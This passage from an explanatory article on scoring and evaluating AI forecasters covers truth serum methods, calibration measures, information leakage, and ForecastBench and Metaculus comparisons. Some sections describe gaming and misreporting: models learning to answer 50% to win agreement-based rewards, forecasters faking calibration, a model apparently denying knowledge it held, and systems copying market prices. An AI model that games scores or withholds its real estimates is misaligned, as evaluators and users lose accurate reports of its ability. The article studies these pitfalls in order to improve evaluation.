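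*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range scenarios. In these scenarios, the method relies even more on the assumption that the other group's judgment is sound, because few people have a record of forecasting distant events.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring discourages a forecaster from reporting an unusual opinion. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward one. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

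score for the answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. A second part of the score uses a version of the log score to reward accurate predictions of the shares.

For example, an organiser asks many experts whether a pandemic will kill 100 million people this century. Everyone agrees beforehand that either 60% or 20% of experts think it will, and that the two cases are equally likely. An expert who thinks "yes" treats their own opinion as evidence for the first case. By Bayes' rule they give it a probability of 75%, so they predict that 50% of experts will say "yes". An expert who thinks "no" gives the first case a probability of one third and predicts that 33% will say "yes". If everyone else is honest, the answers score as follows.

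| Answer | If 60% think "yes" | If 20% think "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 |

An expert who thinks "yes" has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, for answering "yes" and −0.19 for answering "no". An expert who thinks "no" has an expected score of 0.05 for answering "no" and −0.28 for answering "yes". Both score best on average by answering honestly, even when their opinion is in the minority.

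The method requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and expect one another to be honest. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. Honest opinions can still be wrong, and the method does not check them against what happens. In the first case above, "yes" scores 0.34 whether or not the pandemic happens.

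### When everyone makes the same mistake

The two Covid-19 teams agreed closely about policies, but agreement doesn't establish accuracy, and a score based on it wouldn't have penalised an error that both teams shared. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and had already reached almost 317,000 in 2021 by late September.

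This weakness is worse when the forecasters are copies of one model. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has read an obscure article and wonders whether to use it. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it. Fifty copies of a model that search in the same way would all find it or all miss it, and the chance that they all miss it is about 90%, so the forecaster has an incentive to ignore it.

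Reinforcement learning could also produce the effortless agreement that a conscientious participant is supposed to prevent. If every copy learns to answer 50% to every question, each predicts the others' answers perfectly. Using different companies' models helps less than one might hope because, as Gupta and Joshi report, leading models share many errors.

A developer who wants to train on unsettled questions should therefore compare the model with forecasters who have a record on settled ones, as the 2021 experiment did. Mixing in questions with known outcomes, without telling the model which they are, would also help, because a model that had learned to copy a shared error would lose reward on some of these.

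### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some forecasts can be shown to be wrong before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The two forecasts' Brier scores add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whoever wins. Changing both forecasts to 50% would improve the total to 0.50 in either case. If the model were willing to buy bets that pay $1 at its stated odds, someone could sell it one on each candidate for a total of $1.20, pay out $1 after the election and keep 20 cents.

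Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. If a model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the measure is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give 0.010. Probabilities of 89% and 1% are also 10 points away from adding up to 100%, but give 0.057, because a log score penalizes errors near certainty more.

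The researchers made ten checks of this kind and applied them to questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles. For five of the checks, the table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed, counting any inconsistency at least as bad as the 50% and 60% example, and the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across several models. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate. Each cell gives the result for platform questions first, then the result for news questions.

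| Requirement | Failed by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| P(A) equals its average over B and not-B | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

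These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. The correlations suggest that some checks can help compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known. Part of the relationship reflects general ability, since errors on a broad knowledge test also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate about real outcomes.

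A forecaster who always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks. This forecaster fails the table's rule for conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and also fails a version of that rule with three events. Those two checks tracked accuracy best. But a forecaster who is certain of a false, coherent story can pass all ten, so it is safer to add consistency checks to a proper score than to replace the score with them. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random or having an opponent look for the ones a model will fail.

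### Testing conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins. An organiser can score it only when the condition is met. Honest reporting is still the forecaster's best strategy if the forecast doesn't affect whether the condition is met, but scores accumulate slowly. If each condition has a 5% chance, a hundred questions yield about five scores.

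A correct conditional forecast can also mislead the person who asked for it. Karger and colleagues point out that governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. In the invented figures below, a severe and a mild epidemic are equally likely, and masks cut deaths by 10% in both.

| Epidemic | Chance of a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Deaths without one |
|---|---|---|---|
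| Severe | 80% | 270,000 | 300,000 |
| Mild | 20% | 90,000 | 100,000 |

If there is a mandate, the epidemic is probably severe, and the correct forecast is 0.8 × 270,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 234,000 deaths. Without a mandate, the correct forecast is 140,000. Someone who compared these forecasts would wrongly conclude that masks kill 94,000 people. In the policy tournament, Karger and colleagues instead asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. That is the causal question policymakers care about, but no outcome can settle it, because we can observe what happens with the policy or without it, but not both.

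Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI still trails the top superforecasters on such questions.

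The institute tests causal forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows with and without the change. They can then score ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts about the same game. The real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, so the useful result will be how much worse a model does on causal questions than on ordinary ones, if that gap is similar outside the game.

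## Checking that a model is both calibrated and informed

A calibration test alone can't show a developer whether a model's stated confidence is useful. In the rain example, Ada said 50% every day and was perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts didn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### The three parts of a Brier score

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into calibration, resolution and the uncertainty of the events themselves. For each probability r that a forecaster uses, let w be the share of all forecasts that state it, and h the share of those events that happened. Let b be the share of all events that happened. Then:

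Brier score = Σ w(r − h)² − Σ w(h − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is the calibration error, which should be low. The second is resolution, which should be high. The third, base uncertainty, depends only on the events, so the forecaster can't change it.

Suppose 50 events each have a 90% chance of happening and another 50 each have a 10% chance. Exactly as many happen as expected, 45 in the first group and 5 in the second.

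| Forecasts for the likely and unlikely events | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The first two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second knows which events are likely. The last four have the same resolution because they sort the events into the same two groups, even though the last gives the higher probability to the less likely group. A developer can correct errors like these by replacing each stated probability with how often events given that probability happened, measured on separate questions. No such correction helps the first forecaster, who would need to learn something about the events.

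Base uncertainty makes it hard to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. If only 5% of events happen, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, which looks better than the well-informed forecaster's 0.09 in the table. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same effect distorts averages within a set. Its example mixes 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other events averages 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% chance, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, averages about 0.10. The paper recommends reporting the log score and calibration as well as the Brier score.

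### How to fake good calibration

Suppose a forecaster has given ten events a 60% chance and only four have happened. Five more events are certain to happen. If the forecaster honestly says 100% for these, expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.13. If the forecaster says 60% instead, nine of the fifteen events given 60% have happened, which is 60%, so ECE falls to zero. But the Brier score worsens from 0.19 to 0.24.

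*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a forecaster can always achieve perfect calibration by being dishonest. Events come in threes: a coin toss, then something that certainly won't happen, then something that certainly will. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%, but over many tosses the share of heads will usually differ a little from 50%, so their calibration is slightly off. A dishonest forecaster says 50% for the toss, then says 50% again for the event that won't happen if the coin landed heads, or for the event that will if it landed tails. Exactly half of the events given 50% then happen, so calibration is perfect, but the average Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167, which is worse.

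A forecaster can also improve their expected ECE without seeing any outcomes. With the 100 events in the table, honest forecasts of 90% and 10% have an average ECE of about 0.033, because luck moves each group's frequency slightly away from its true chance. Always saying 50% has an average ECE of about 0.024, since luck matters less in one group of 100 than in two groups of 50. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that under every previously known calibration measure, replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never makes the result worse and often improves it.

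Luck also makes ECE depend on the number of questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spreads forecasts evenly over ten bins has an average ECE of about 0.10 on 100 questions and 0.03 on 1,000. Two models' ECEs are therefore comparable only if the evaluator uses the same number of questions and the same bins.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the better-calibrated forecaster is less useful. A hundred cardinals are choosing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won, double the forecast rate. But the informed forecaster gave the winner ten times the probability and has a better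 Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

### Passing the test with no knowledge

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become well calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts and outcomes chooses each next outcome.

A fixed rule wouldn't work, because the opponent could predict each forecast, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster therefore has to choose partly at random. A later, simpler proof uses a method like this one:

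1. Use only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keep a record of how often it has rained after each.
2. If the record for one of them is exactly right, or empty, use that forecast.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts, such as 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one.
4. Choose between them at random, with odds that balance the two errors.

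Such a pair must exist in step 3, because it can't rain too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%. With balanced odds, the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing rain over a dry day. Haghtalab and colleagues note that Foster and Vohra guarantee that total calibration error grows no faster than the number of forecasts to the power of two thirds. The guaranteed limit on the average error is therefore a tenth as large with a thousand times as many forecasts.

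A long record of good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything. If past weather doesn't help to predict tomorrow's, this method's resolution will be close to zero, and its Brier score will reflect that lack of information. An evaluator can block the method by collecting every forecast before revealing any outcomes, but a forecaster could still be well calibrated by giving the historical frequency every time.

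### Calibration measures that reward honesty

The Brier score rewards honesty, but it doesn't measure calibration alone. Someone who honestly says 50% for fair coins still scores 0.25, however many coins they forecast. Researchers have therefore looked for a truthful calibration measure, which would approach zero for a calibrated forecaster and which forecasters couldn't expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs.

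Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the first approximate solution. Their measure selects a random subset containing half the forecasts on average, calculates their smoothed calibration error, and averages the result over all possible selections. A forecaster who wants to cancel out an earlier error can't tell whether that error will count. In the example with fifteen forecasts, claiming 60% for the five certain events lowers the total smoothed error from 2 to 0 if every forecast counts, but only from about 1.1 to 0.8 with random selection. Misreporting can still help a little, but an honest forecaster's expected error is guaranteed to be at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable.

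Hartline and colleagues removed the remaining incentive for forecasts made before any outcome is known. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), splits the forecasts at a random threshold q between 0 and 1. With T forecasts, where r is a forecast and y its outcome (1 or 0), it is the average over q of

[(Σ of r − y for forecasts below q)² + (Σ of r − y for the others)²] ÷ T²

Ordinary ECE favours large groups because luck partly cancels out within them. ATB avoids this by adding up the errors in each group before squaring, without dividing by the group's size. The variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the forecasts are grouped, so merging groups no longer reduces the effect of luck. The expected ATB is the error the forecasts would have against the true probabilities, plus Σp(1 − p)/T². Honest forecasts minimise this sum because they make the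 first term zero and the second doesn't depend on the forecasts.

For the 100 events in the table, honest forecasts have an expected ATB of 0.0009. Always saying 50% has the same expected ATB only because exactly half of the events are likely. If each event instead had an even chance of being likely or unlikely, always saying 50% would have an expected ATB of 0.0025.

These guarantees don't automatically extend to models that answer questions. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that when a question has several possible answers, applying a truthful yes-or-no measure to the model's stated confidence does not produce a truthful measure. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that a measure based on the worst result under any proper scoring rule does not reward honesty, even though each rule does so on its own. A developer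 can avoid most of these difficulties by ranking models on a proper score and using calibration measures only to find out what went wrong.

### Is a calibrated report candid?

A stated confidence is candid if it is the model's own best estimate. Calibration tests can't establish this because they only compare stated confidence with outcomes. A forecaster who knew which of 100 events were likely but said 50% for all of them would be perfectly calibrated if half of them happened, despite withholding that knowledge. A forecaster can also be candid but badly calibrated if they honestly misjudge their own ability.

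Researchers can look inside a model for signs of a private estimate, which they can't do with a person. They can read the token probability of an answer, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. If, on new questions, the probe separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence does, the stated confidence leaves out information that the model contains.

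In the abstention experiments described earlier, both Moon's small models and Gemma 27B had information about their chances of being right that they didn't fully use when deciding whether to answer.

That isn't evidence of deliberate concealment, because a probe learns from the outcomes and may detect patterns, such as an unusual subject, that the model never uses to judge its answers. Token probabilities can mislead in the other direction. Yaldiz and colleagues found that they were close to 1 after written reasoning, so a candid model that then wrote "about 60%" would appear to be understating its confidence. Researchers can check whether the model uses a signal by changing that signal inside the model and seeing whether its answers or stated confidence also change.

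Changing the prompt can also reveal knowledge that a model has denied having. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when President Biden had met China's President Xi in 2023. It said there was no public record of a meeting, consistent with its official knowledge cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They caution that in October newspapers had already discussed a November visit, so the model may have guessed. But if it did know the date, its first answer was not candid, and anyone who used it to forecast events in November 2023 would have overestimated its skill.

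### How many questions a comparison needs

To compare two models, an evaluator should give both the same questions and look at the difference between their scores on each one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the number of independent questions needed for the 95% interval around an average gap of 0.01 to exclude zero is

(1.96 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 385

The figure of 385 questions assumes that the measured gap is exactly 0.01. A model with a true lead of 0.01 will show a smaller gap about half the time, so 385 questions give only about an even chance of a clear result. An 80% chance requires about 785 questions.

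Testing each model on a different set requires far more questions, because one set may be harder than another by chance. If each model's scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25, the evaluator would need about 4,800 questions per model to detect the same gap.

Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose questions come in groups of ten that all depend on one event, such as an election, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. Each group then provides as much information as about 2.7 independent questions, so the evaluator needs roughly 1,400 questions instead of 385. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and changing the forecast date each time, so that one election can't decide the result.

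### Leaks of later information

Tests on past events can supply hundreds of settled questions at once, but the model must not have information from after the forecast date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes between leaks of such information through the evidence a model receives and leaks through its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The choice of questions can leak information too.

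A model can sometimes infer the answer to a question just from knowing that it has been settled, as with the earlier question about the minister's resignation. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons like this. They recommend including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

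Questions written from news articles after the event can be so specific that they hint at the answer. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. Using such hints, even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions from the same set.

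Paleka and colleagues also found that search engines can leak later information even when users restrict results by date. A search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January–September 2024, returned a page highlighting its Nobel Peace Prize, which it won that October. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date became strongly linked with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Search rankings can reflect later events, and this is hard to correct even if a filter removes the pages that mention them.

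As the GPT-4o example suggests, a model may have information about events after its official knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing only on events from at least a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, from after the model's release. Even then, developers may add later facts to the instructions a chatbot receives. Claude's instructions reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's knowledge ended in November 2024.

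Evaluators can also test for memorization directly. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies models that use old central-bank statements to help predict the economy but may have memorized what happened next. In one test, the model gets only a date and must give the outcome. Another compares successive versions of a model, each trained on text up to a known date, to see whether they do better on outcomes their training could have included. Economic data provide few cases, however, and too few outcomes differed within a single year to tell whether a model had memorized particular quarters.

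Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved these leaks inflated any published result. But a developer who reports that a model beats human forecasters on past events should show that the model couldn't have used leaked information. Questions about future events avoid the problem, though the results take longer.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of forecasts about events that haven't happened yet. Every two weeks, the institute asks 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, taken from betting and forecasting sites.

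*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test and found that expert forecasters beat the best model (p = 0.01). *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

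The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, gathers news, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16.

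High p-values like these don't prove equality, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. To demonstrate parity, the institute would have to choose the largest gap it considers unimportant and show that the interval around the measured difference lies within that gap. The institute says only that the results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead.

A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges that the human forecasts are old and plans a new round for autumn 2026.

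The age of the forecasts matters because no recent system has answered the same questions as the superforecasters. To compare them, the institute adjusts for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. On dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from the results of many models. The comparison therefore depends on a chain of models that answered overlapping sets of questions, and Bastani and colleagues warn that it becomes less certain when forecasters have fewer questions in common.

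Good Judgment also argued that many market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, depend on statistics rather than judgment about new situations. Paleka and colleagues had criticised an early version of ForecastBench for its narrow range of questions, about half of which came from a single database of armed conflict. The July result is good evidence that, on this mix of questions, AI systems can match the combined forecasts of superforecasters who answer once. We can learn little from it about how AI systems compare with teams that update their forecasts over several months.

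### Metaculus's live tournaments

Metaculus's tournaments meet some of these objections because human professionals and AI systems (bots) answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. Bots forecast in the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones didn't affect the choice.

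For a yes-or-no event that happens, the AI team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), so zero means a tie. The last column of the table converts the average score into how much less probability the bots gave to the actual outcome on a typical question. (For numerical questions, this is probability density.)

| Season | AI team's average score | 95% interval | Shortfall in probability |
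|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 | 0.3% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies the rough interval in the table. The estimated gap is smaller in summer than in spring, but the interval is wider, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the true gap is small.

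The spring comparison covered 99 questions. Its interval implies that score differences had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the interval around a gap of 1.25 points would exclude zero only with about 800 similar questions. The summer's gap of 0.26 points would require nearly 19,000, and a gap that small hardly matters to anyone who uses the forecasts.

The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because the interval for the second quarter of 2025 doesn't overlap with the interval for either 2026 season. Individual professionals still had an advantage over individual bots. In summer 2026, they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding weaker bots to the AI team lowered its score. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

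Most of the questions are short-term, so neither side had to forecast years ahead. But Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier results as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", and the 2026 results don't support that claim.

### How much of the score comes from the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives systems on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can get a good score by copying that price instead of forecasting. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

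In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (August 2026) measured how well copying scores on the leaderboard's Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The table shows difficulty-adjusted results on market questions.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
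|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone who copied the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price improved their index by a median of 15.7 points per run. (The gap in the table is slightly larger because it compares the medians of the two sets of runs.) The models would have done even better by copying the price unchanged. The superforecasters also had the advantage of seeing market prices. They beat the copied price by 4.7 points, and Cassi beat it by 5.7.

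Dominus also tested each of 527 forecasters and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price if each is tested alone. Dominus argues that this is fair because others had singled them out before the analysis.

The test compared these 442 with the price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price reflects ten more days of news and is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the price shown. Dominus also compared the 273 leaderboard entries with the price forecasters saw and found that 204 did no better than copying it. This comparison is fairer, but it uses only each entry's overall score and does not test whether the gap could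 be due to chance.

The superforecasters' result also depends on only 57 settled market questions, so their true lead is uncertain. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a system copied it, since an independent forecaster with the same evidence could reach a similar number. Most entrants haven't published the instructions they gave their systems, so Dominus makes no claim about how the systems arrived at their forecasts.

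Another weakness of the published index is that it can change when the forecasts don't. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market in Brier score was still 0.0173. The index fell because its formula includes the average difficulty of the whole question set, which had risen. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8, but neither figure is comparable with an August score.

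### Scoring what a forecaster adds

Paleka and colleagues propose scoring a forecasting system by how much it improves on the crowd's forecast. The evaluator can then show every system the crowd's forecast, because copying it scores zero. Like the subtraction in a peer score, this preserves the incentive for honesty.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still add information to it. Suppose the market price is typically off by 10 percentage points and a model by 15, and their errors are independent. Averaging them with a weight of about 69% on the price and 31% on the model reduces the typical error to 8.3 points, so someone who already knows the price would benefit from the model's forecast. An evaluator can measure this benefit by choosing the weights on one set of questions and testing the combined forecast on another.

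The reference must match what the forecaster knew. Comparing a system's forecast with a price from ten days later penalises the system for missing news it could not have seen, while using an old price gives too much credit to a system that can look up the current one. ForecastBench's organisers told Dominus that they use the due-date price because systems on the main leaderboard have tools. The organisers would also need a record of what each system had found by the time it made its forecast for the comparison to be fair.

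Dominus suggests applying the same idea to tests that give the model other kinds of help. A medical test, for example, may include the treatment guidelines, and a question-answering test may include the relevant passage. If following the guidelines word for word gets 80% of cases right, a model that gets 82% right has added two percentage points, and the evaluator needs enough cases to tell that gain from luck.
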